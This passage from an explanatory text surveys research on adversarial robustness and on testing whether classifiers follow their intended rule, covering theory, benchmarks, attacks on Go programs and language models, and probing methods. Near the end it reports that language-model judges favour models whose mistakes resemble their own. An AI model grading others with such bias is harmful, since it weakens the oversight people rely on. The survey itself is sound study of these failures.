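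The amount of computation required is a more immediate obstacle. The diffusion classifier needed about 100,000 times as much computation per image as ResNet-50 and was slightly less accurate on photographs. It has to score the image under every label, with many noise samples for each, so the computation grows with the number of labels. Li and colleagues say that using such classifiers currently takes an impractical amount of computation, although training one took them only about three days on a single graphics processor. Chen and colleagues' improved classifier first discards unlikely labels using a coarse version of the image, which reduces the diffusion classifier's computation by a factor of 89. It still needs more than 1,000 times as much computation as ResNet-50.

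## Whether robustness needs a more complex model

Modelling more of the input does not by itself make a classifier robust. Another possibility is that robust rules exist but are more complex than the rules developers usually train. An accurate rule only has to be right on inputs that occur, while a robust rule also has to be right on every slightly altered version of them. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) lists three things that robustness might require: more training examples, more computation to find the rule, or a more complex rule. Theorists have constructed artificial problems for each of these, but it is harder to tell which one limits classifiers of real images.

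### Simple accurate rules and complex robust ones

Nakkiran starts with two equally common labels, +1 and −1, and n features. Each feature equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49, independently of the others. An attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.5.

Suppose the classifier adds up 40,000 features. For a plus input, the sum is 800 on average, with a standard deviation of 200. It has the wrong sign only if it falls more than four standard deviations below its average, which happens for about 0.003% of inputs. Random noise of up to 0.5 on each feature raises this error rate to about 0.006%. But an attacker who lowers every feature by 0.5 lowers the sum by 20,000, because the small changes add up, as they do when many tiny pixel changes fool a linear image classifier.

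| Rule | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Use one feature | 51% | 51% |
| Add three features | 51.5% | 13% |
| Add all 40,000 features | 99.997% | 0% |
| Round each feature to +1 or −1, then add all of them | 99.997% | 99.997% |

Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier, whatever its weights, has a robust error rate above some fixed level, however many features there are. If each weight is either 0 or 1, making the classifier more accurate also makes it less robust. Rounding avoids this trade-off because it undoes any shift smaller than 1. Tsipras and colleagues had argued that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict on some tasks. Nakkiran's example shows that the kind of classifier can also cause this conflict, even when the task allows both.

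Rounding makes a rule only slightly more complex, so Nakkiran constructed another task in which a robust rule must be far more complex than an ordinary one. Each input contains a string z of n random bits, and the label is g(z), where g is very hard to compute. The input also contains a faint copy of the label, no larger than the attacker's limit. A classifier that reads this copy is always right unless an attacker erases it, in which case the classifier has to compute g(z) from the bits. If g assigns its labels at random, the only general method is to store them all, which takes about 10¹⁵ entries for 50 bits. Any classifier that runs much faster has a robust accuracy barely above one half, although a perfectly robust rule exists. In a fuller version, Nakkiran repeats the faint signal across many features, so a simple rule can also withstand random noise.

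The faint copy is what Ilyas and colleagues call a non-robust feature. Nakkiran concedes that such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests that a more realistic one would be too hard only for networks of a particular size. His examples prove that robustness can require a more complex model, but they don't prove that it does for photographs.

### When robustness needs more data

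Sometimes the robust rule is simple but hard to learn from few examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study inputs with d features that scatter around a point θ for label 1 and around −θ for label −1, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every direction. The length of θ is about √d, and σ can grow in proportion to the fourth root of d, so each feature on its own reveals little about the label. Yet a learner can reach 99% accuracy from one training example by multiplying the example by its label and using the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

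Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. The sign of a single feature predicts the label correctly only 58% of the time. The classifier learned from one example is more than 99.9% accurate, but its robust accuracy is only about one half if an attacker can shift each feature by 0.25. The ideal weights all have size 1, but noise in the training example gives the learned weights an average size of about 4, and the attack's effect on the classifier's score is proportional to that average. Averaging four examples reduces the noise enough to raise robust accuracy above 99.9%.

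The number of examples needed for robustness grows with the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for shifts of up to ε, it is roughly proportional to

ε² × √d

apart from a logarithmic factor, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. With too few examples, every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy of about one half. A linear classifier is already the best choice for this problem, so a more complex model would not help.

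This result assumes that the learner knows nothing about θ in advance. A learner with a suitable inductive bias could need fewer examples, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building more prior knowledge into networks might make them more robust. Real images may also have less noise than the model assumes.

In their other model, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label's pattern slightly more than half the time, much as in Nakkiran's task. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. A robust linear classifier needs a number of examples roughly proportional to ε² × d, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs only one, for any shift smaller than 1. Rounding is a simple non-linear step, yet it replaces a large amount of data. It does not help in the bell-curve model, because those features have no fixed values that rounding could restore.

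Schmidt and colleagues tested this on real images. On MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits, a network needed far fewer examples to become robust when they added a fixed thresholding layer. The original network could have learned the same thresholds, so the layer only restricted what it could compute. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, thresholding made no significant difference. A network trained on altered CIFAR-10 photographs resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but only 47% of test images, although it classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly.

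### Smoothness and the number of parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate robustness to the number of adjustable weights, or parameters, in a model. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between a change in a model's output and the change in the input that causes it. If this constant is small, a small alteration cannot change the output much. For a model with p parameters that closely fits n training examples with d values each, they prove that

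Lipschitz constant ≥ about √(n × d / p)

ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A model can fit the examples with about n parameters, but it needs about n × d to fit them smoothly.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so n × d is about 154 million. If the law applied directly, a model with 50,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55. The bound would be about 10 with 1.5 million parameters and 1 with 154 million.

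The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are coin tosses. In many dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most inputs, so it is unlikely to match many random labels. The probability that a function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is at most about exp(−n × d / L²). A family of models with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so for one of them to fit, p must be at least about n × d / L². Rearranging this gives the law.

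The theorem depends on three assumptions. The model's output must change gradually as its parameters change, and the parameters cannot be extremely large. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which makes smooth functions nearly constant over most inputs. Isoperimetry holds for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. The labels must contain some noise, and the model's training error must be below the noise level. Stopping training earlier avoids this last condition, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which it improved robustness.

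*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that, without the second assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension of the original theorem from squared error to the losses commonly used for classifiers.

The law gives a minimum size, and a larger model can still be fragile. For instance, Frei and colleagues' proof that training finds a fragile network holds for any number of hidden units. A model with many parameters can also follow a simple rule. Bubeck and Sellke show that about n × d parameters are enough for smoothness by constructing a model that stores every training example and lets each one influence only nearby inputs. This model is much like a template or nearest-neighbour classifier, which is easy to describe but takes a lot of memory.

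### Adversarial training and model capacity

Adversarial training searches for a robust rule directly. If θ now stands for a model's weights and δ for an alteration within the attacker's limit, the goal is to

minimise over θ the average of [maximum over δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)]

The inner step searches for the alteration that most harms the current model's performance, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered input. For a linear classifier, the inner step can be solved exactly. The damage is then proportional to the total size of the weights, so training favors a smaller total.

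For a neural network, developers can only approximate the worst alteration, usually by refining an alteration over about ten steps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that each training update then takes nine times as much computation. The approximation can also miss damaging alterations, so researchers test the finished model with separate, stronger attacks.

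Adversarial training can find a robust rule only if the model can represent one. In Nakkiran's task with 40,000 features, adversarial training would fail for every linear classifier. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported a similar limit for small neural networks. In Bubeck and Sellke's summary of the results on handwritten digits, robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, the chance level for ten digits, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached roughly 95% at 3 million. Ordinary accuracy can require far fewer parameters. The logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s with 98.4% accuracy had 785.

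Bubeck and Sellke compare these figures with their law, which predicts that a robust digit classifier needs between 1 and 10 million parameters. They replace the 784 pixels with an "effective dimension" of 15 to 150, because real digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. The prediction is closer to the figures than the usual rule of one parameter per example, but it covers a wide range and depends on the dimension chosen. Similar reasoning suggested that a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest networks trained for this purpose had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call the whole comparison highly speculative.

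### Evidence that robust rules already exist

If images with different labels were nearly identical, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checked four image datasets for such images by measuring the distance between images with different labels. The distance is the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

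| Dataset | Usual limit on the attack | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

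These figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. In every dataset, images with different labels are more than twice the attack limit apart, so an attacker cannot turn two of them into the same image. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists whenever all possible images are separated in this way. The rule gives an input the label of the closest possible image. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods.

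The rule requires knowing every possible image in each category, which no training set provides. A new photograph of a dog may be closer to a cat in the training set than to any dog there, even if it is far from all the training images. Separation also doesn't limit how complex a robust rule must be. In Nakkiran's task with the hard function, inputs with different labels always differ by at least 1 in some feature, yet every robust rule takes an impractical amount of computation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a learner can find a perfectly accurate one, and argues that this doesn't mean the robust one can be learned.

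Experiments by Yang and colleagues support the view that learning is a large part of the difficulty. After adversarial training, a CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. They also combined TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. Adding dropout raised robust accuracy on test images from 48.6% to 52.3%. Ordinary accuracy was still only 84.7%, compared with 93.8% for a normally trained network, so dropout did not remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

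Simplicity bias may make robustness harder to learn. In a small experiment, *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) trained three neural networks on a problem with two labels. All three learned simpler boundaries than robustness required, and a nearest-neighbour classifier was much more robust. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) found that simpler classifiers did better in adversarial training, but by "simpler" it means that the network learns to distinguish fewer labels, so the two results are compatible.

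Fragility is also not specific to deep networks. Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, studied kernel classifiers, which label an input by adding up its weighted similarities to training examples, and found them non-robust in ways similar to neural networks. Kernel classifiers can draw very complicated boundaries, so this is evidence that flexibility alone does not bring robustness. Wang recommends aiming for robustness explicitly, either by choosing a suitable family of models or by training for robust accuracy.

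### Robust accuracy on image benchmarks

CIFAR-10 is the most closely studied test of how far training for robustness can go. When an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, the usual limit, the best published robust accuracy was about 47% in 2018. It had reached 71% when Bartoldson and colleagues began their study, and they raised it to 74%. They trained their best model on 300 million artificial images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

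To estimate what further scaling could achieve, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which combines performance on altered and unaltered images:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The terms with A and B shrink as the model and the dataset grow, while E remains. B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial images are. The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect data. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This is about a billion times the computation used for the best model, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. It also assumes that training methods stay the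 same. Bartoldson and colleagues reached the previous record with 20% less training computation by choosing a better balance between model size and data.

In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed participants images altered to fool their best network, and estimated that human accuracy also levels off at about 90%. In roughly 10% of cases, the alteration had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. This complicates the argument from separation, because even though the original photographs are far apart, an altered photograph can look like something else to a person before it comes close to any other photograph in the dataset. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy would have to give such images their original labels, so the benchmark would again reward something other than the intended rule.

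*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares results for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with those for ordinary models. The last column below includes only models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

| Benchmark and attack limit | Average ordinary accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
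|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness levels per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 brightness levels per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4 brightness levels per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the per-pixel limit had a robust accuracy of 75.3% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's comparison end in 2024, so the lack of a higher robust accuracy may mean that progress stalled or that researchers moved on to other problems. Another model had the highest ordinary accuracy of those tested under the same limit, 4.3 points below the best ordinary model. It combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one, much as the malware detectors combined a monotonic classifier with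 an ordinary one.

### Larger language models and more reasoning

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested language models of different sizes on classification tasks and found that, without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to benefit from adversarial training. For all the models tested, attackers gained more from additional computation than defenders did, although the trends suggested that this might eventually reverse for very large, adversarially trained models.

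A model can also use more computation by reasoning for longer before it answers, which doesn't require a larger model. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. More reasoning lowered the success rate of many kinds of attack, in many cases to close to zero, even without adversarial training for those tasks. There were important exceptions, so longer reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness in general.

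### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a favourable test of whether great capability brings robustness, because the rules define exactly who wins and the strongest programs learn by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent throughout training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent specifically to defeat KataGo, one of the best programs. This opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

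The opponent was not a strong Go player, but it won by leading KataGo into serious mistakes that had not appeared in KataGo's ordinary games. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. KataGo's average strength was therefore a poor guide to how it would perform against an opponent looking for weaknesses, just as a high test score is a poor guide to robust accuracy.

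Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair the weakness: adversarial training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new opponents, and replacing the convolutional network that Go programs normally use with a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped the known strategies, but newly trained opponents defeated all three, mostly with variations of the original strategy. Because the vision transformer was also beaten, the weakness was not specific to convolutional networks.

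## How to tell whether a model is doing the intended job

Researchers found KataGo's weakness by training an opponent to look for it, and classifiers need the same kind of search. If two rules give the same answers on a test set, testing them on more inputs like those won't distinguish them, so a tester has to find inputs on which they disagree.

### A procedure, worked through on a toxicity classifier

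Suppose a forum uses a classifier to flag toxic comments, and the classifier agrees with human moderators on 92% of 1,000 held-out comments. (The comments and figures in this example are invented.)

The tester first writes down the intended rule, for instance that a comment is toxic if it attacks, threatens or demeans a person or group. This settles some awkward cases in advance. Under this rule, a comment that quotes an insult in order to report it is not toxic, but a politely worded comment can be. If the moderators cannot agree on such cases, the job is not yet defined well enough to test.

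Next, the tester lists other rules that would score about as well as the intended one on ordinary comments. One such rule flags any comment that contains an insulting word, and another flags any mention of a group that people often attack. The classifier's assumptions suggest more rules to list. For example, a filter that only checks which words appear must follow a rule that ignores their order.

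The tester then writes comments on which the rules give different answers.

| Comment | Intended rule | Insulting word | Mention of a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot." | Toxic | Toxic | Fine |
| "He called me an idiot, so I reported him." | Fine | Toxic | Fine |
| "Our Muslim neighbours brought us dinner." | Fine | Fine | Toxic |
| "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote." | Toxic | Fine | Fine |

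Finally, the tester runs the classifier and compares its answers with the columns. If the classifier flags the second comment and misses the fourth, it is behaving like the insulting-word rule.

Most classifiers follow a mixture of rules, so the tester needs many comments of each kind. The tester should also report the error rate for each kind separately, as with worst-group accuracy. If the classifier makes no mistakes on n independently written comments of one kind, its true error rate on that kind is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 30 comments therefore rules out only error rates above about 10%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes a perfect score on about 300.

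An ordinary test set can't replace this step. If reports of insults make up 1% of the forum's comments, a random sample of 1,000 comments contains only about ten of them.

The tester should also withhold some of the new comments from the developer, because a classifier can learn the test comments without learning the intended rule. Because of underspecification, the tester needs to repeat the tests whenever the developer retrains the classifier.

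The procedure can only expose a rival rule that someone has thought of or found by chance while writing test comments. Several tools help testers find rival rules and write test inputs, but each can miss something.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the people who build a dataset also make small edits to some of its test examples that change the correct label. For example, they took a film review that praised the premise and the jokes but said the film failed to connect with its audience, and made it favourable by changing a few phrases. Most of the original wording remains, so a model that relies on a shortcut in that wording will tend to predict the wrong label.

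A contrast set is a group of examples made by slightly editing one original, usually in ways that change the correct label. A model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every example right, including the original. Adversarial examples also involve small changes, but their correct label stays the same. A classifier that ignored all small changes would therefore resist every adversarial example but fail every contrast set in which the label changes.

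Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten language datasets and tested strong models of the time on them. Four of the results are below, as percentages. The reading-comprehension task gives partial credit.

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Statements about pairs of photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
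| Reading comprehension with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching a phrase to the right word | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The consistency scores in the last column are not directly comparable with the accuracies, because getting a whole set right is harder than getting one example right. Each film review had one edited version. If the model's mistakes on the original and edited reviews were unrelated, it would get both right in 0.938 × 0.842 = 79% of cases, which is close to the actual 77.8%. The consistency score for film reviews therefore adds little information beyond the drop in accuracy.

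The phrase-attachment result is more revealing. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". If the model's mistakes on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right in about 30% of cases, but it did so in only 17.3%. It tended to give both versions the same answer, so it got one right and the other wrong. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it relied on whether the verb or the noun usually goes with the preposition, and almost never used the rest of the phrase. The same model had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark for analysing sentences.

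Gardner and colleagues tested whether the edited examples were simply harder by having people who had not written them answer at least 100 original and 100 edited examples from each of four datasets. People scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited examples. On film reviews, their score fell from 94.3% to 93.9%, so difficulty explains almost none of the model's drop there.

For many datasets, one person can write 1,000 edited examples for a contrast set in about a week. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". A failure proves that the model's rule differs from the intended one near that example, but a pass doesn't prove that the two rules match, since nobody can write every possible edit.

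### CheckList

Contrast sets start from existing examples, so they don't cover situations that the dataset lacks. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a more systematic method from software testing, which they call CheckList. The tester fills in a grid. Its rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and its columns are three types of test:

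- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known labels, such as "The food is not poor."
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint, for instance, should not make its tone more positive.

Invariance and directional tests work on unlabeled text, because they only compare a model's answers before and after the text is changed. A directional test checks, on examples, the kind of property that a monotonic classifier guarantees for all inputs.

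A tester can generate many test sentences from one template. For example, "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" gives 1,000 sentences when each slot has ten options.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. One test used sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The three services failed on 90–100% of these. BERT failed on 84.8% and RoBERTa on 7.2%, although their accuracies on the standard benchmark were close (92.7% and 94.8%). These systems date from 2019 and 2020, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current ones.

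CheckList also helped a team responsible for a commercial service find new bugs, even though they had already tested the service extensively. In another study, developers who used CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as those who did not, and found almost three times as many bugs.

A thousand sentences from one template are much less informative than a thousand independent comments, because a model will often get nearly all of the templated sentences right or nearly all of them wrong. The 3/n rule therefore doesn't apply to them. A test can also mislead by using a label the model never learned. BERT failed on 98.4% of neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", and RoBERTa failed on 95.4%, but both had learned only the labels positive and negative. The testers counted an answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. These failures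 may reflect the missing label more than trouble with the word "not".

### A deliberately simple baseline

A tester can measure how well a crude rule does on a benchmark by training a crude classifier. For the forum, that could be a naive Bayes filter that only checks which words appear. Its score shows how much of the benchmark can be solved without word order. BagNets serve this purpose for ImageNet, as partial-input baselines do for language tests.

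Suppose the word filter agrees with the moderators on 88% of the 1,000 comments and the forum's neural network agrees on 92%. The network leads by only four points, so its high score is weak evidence that it uses anything beyond single words.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals. The filter is wrong on 120 comments and the network on 80. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about 10. If they share 60 instead, the network may be relying on much the same evidence as the filter. But the moderators may have mislabeled some of those comments, or the comments may be hard for any method. Someone has to read them to find out.

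A low baseline score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts, because the baseline only tests for rules it can represent. For example, a filter that checks single words will miss a shortcut that depends on two words together, while a neural network might learn it.

### Attribution maps

An attribution method divides a classifier's score among the parts of the input. For naive Bayes, this is exact and easy, because the score is already a sum with one term per word. For a neural network, the division depends on the method. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the layers until each of the d pixels has a share R:

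R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Plotting the shares over the image gives a heatmap of the areas that contributed most.

The title refers to a horse called Hans, who seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he relied on subtle facial expressions of the people questioning him and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

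Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers on a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises local image patterns. Both recognised horses very well. On some horse photographs, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About one fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which nobody had noticed.

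The heatmap suggested that the Fisher vector classifier was using the tag to identify horses, and Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested this directly. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, while the network's hardly changed. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from car to horse.

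The network also used a shortcut. Its input had to be square, so the software padded the edges of images that weren't. In aeroplane photographs, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network used this pattern to recognise aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories, and found it only after a program grouped similar heatmaps, which made an unusual group stand out. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's answers.

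A person reading heatmaps one by one can miss a shortcut, especially one where nobody thinks to look. A heatmap also shows where the evidence is, but not which property of that area matters. If an area contains both an animal's outline and its fur, the heatmap doesn't show whether the classifier uses shape or texture. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) note in *Beyond accuracy* that researchers later found several popular visualisation methods to be misleading. Heatmaps are most useful for suggesting rival rules the classifier might be using, which the tester can then check by editing the input.

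### Testing what a model learns next

The tools described so far test a finished classifier on one task. Developers also adapt large pretrained models (foundation models) to new tasks with little data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this adaptation to test what a model has learned. A few examples don't determine the right answer for every other input, so the model's predictions on those inputs show its inductive bias.

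Their inductive bias probe starts with a hypothesis about the structure behind the data. In the board game Othello, for instance, the hypothesis is that everything relevant about a list of moves is in the board position it leads to. The tester gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the model on a small set of labeled games, which means training it a little further from its existing weights. The tester does this many times with new random labels, and each time records the model's predictions for other games. In this simple case there are two measures:

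respecting positions = probability of the same prediction for two games with the same position

distinguishing positions = probability of different predictions for two games with different positions

Both are necessary. A model that always predicts 0 scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 20 million Othello games to predict the next move. The networks' top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. On the probe, however, the transformer scored 0.70 for respecting positions and 0.62 for distinguishing them. A transformer without any Othello training did about as well on the first measure, at 0.71, and better on the second, at 0.84.

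The likely reason is that the networks treated positions as alike if they allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. A network can predict a legal move without reconstructing the whole board, just as a classifier could sometimes label horse images correctly on that benchmark without recognising the horse.

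Their main experiment concerned planetary orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

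m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor, even for our own solar system. Vafa and colleagues also used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five did not include the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

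This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not require a general law. It is weaker evidence about what the transformer could have learned, because the orbits may not have contained everything needed to work out the force in a new solar system. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does. This objection is weaker for our own solar system, where the fine-tuning data included some of the true forces.

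The probe also has two general limits. The tester has to propose the structure to look for, so they can't tell from a low score what the model uses instead. And the model might represent something that fine-tuning fails to use. Vafa and colleagues accept the second limit because they want to know how a model behaves when someone adapts it, which may not be clear from its internal representations. Their results support the measure's practical value, since networks that did better on the Othello probe were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the board, such as predicting which player had more pieces.

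### Comparing mistakes

If a model follows the same rule as people, it should find the same inputs difficult. Comparing accuracies can't show this, since two equally accurate classifiers can fail on completely different inputs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measure error consistency. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two classifiers, or of a classifier and a person. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong should be

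c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Let c_obs be the actual share. Error consistency is then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

It is 0 if the two share as many mistakes as chance would produce, positive if they share more, and negative if they share fewer.

The forum's word filter and neural network had accuracies of 0.88 and 0.92, so c_exp = 0.88 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.08 = 0.819. Of the 1,000 comments, both were right on 860 and both were wrong on 60, so c_obs = 0.92. This gives κ = (0.92 − 0.819) / (1 − 0.819) = 0.56. If they had shared only ten mistakes, κ would be about zero. If the filter had made all 80 of the network's mistakes, κ would be 0.78, the highest value possible here. It can't reach 1 because their accuracies differ.

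Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image networks on the earlier pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

| Pair | Average error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, was the leading model of that system on other measures, but its mistakes were almost the same as an ordinary network's and barely related to people's. Architecture made little difference across 16 standard networks. Networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, which helps explain why combining several networks may remove fewer mistakes than developers hope.

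A low κ is good evidence that two systems work differently, but a high κ is weaker evidence that they work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same list.

Later studies have made the comparison with people fairer. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used human answers to distorted pictures from modelvshuman, a public collection from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). The study sorted 65 kinds and levels of distortion by how much each reduced people's accuracy. In the most severe group, people were only guessing and hardly agreed with one another, so a model's failure to agree with them there means very little. At the useful levels of difficulty, models trained on both images and text were the most consistently similar to people. On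 moderately distorted pictures, several models came close to people in how often they chose the same wrong label. Overall, no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

A model can become more accurate without becoming more human-like. According to *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of heavily distorted images, the best models now recognise such images better than people do. Their error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, and the paper suggests that better performance may now mean less human-like vision. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025), models' mistakes in reading charts differed reliably from people's. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that recent models make a type of error in describing scenes that suggests they sometimes rely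 on different parts of an image than people do.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted error consistency to compare language models. The original measure counts two wrong answers as agreement even if one model says "cat" and the other "truck". It also ignores confidence, so two models that give an option probabilities of 49% and 51% can count as disagreeing, while 51% and 99% count as the same answer. The adapted measure, CAPA, uses the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities, then corrects for chance in the same way as κ.

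This matters for testing because developers increasingly use one language model to grade another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, at 51% against 41%. The researchers report that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable. If the forum's developer used a second language model to check the first, the second could miss a shortcut that both had learned.

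### What a failure proves

A model can fail a test because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because something about the test stops it from using that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes this distinction from cognitive science. Competence is what a system knows or can do internally, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. Someone who can't read small print without glasses still knows how to read. BERT's failures on neutral sentences may likewise reflect performance rather than competence, since it had no neutral label to give.

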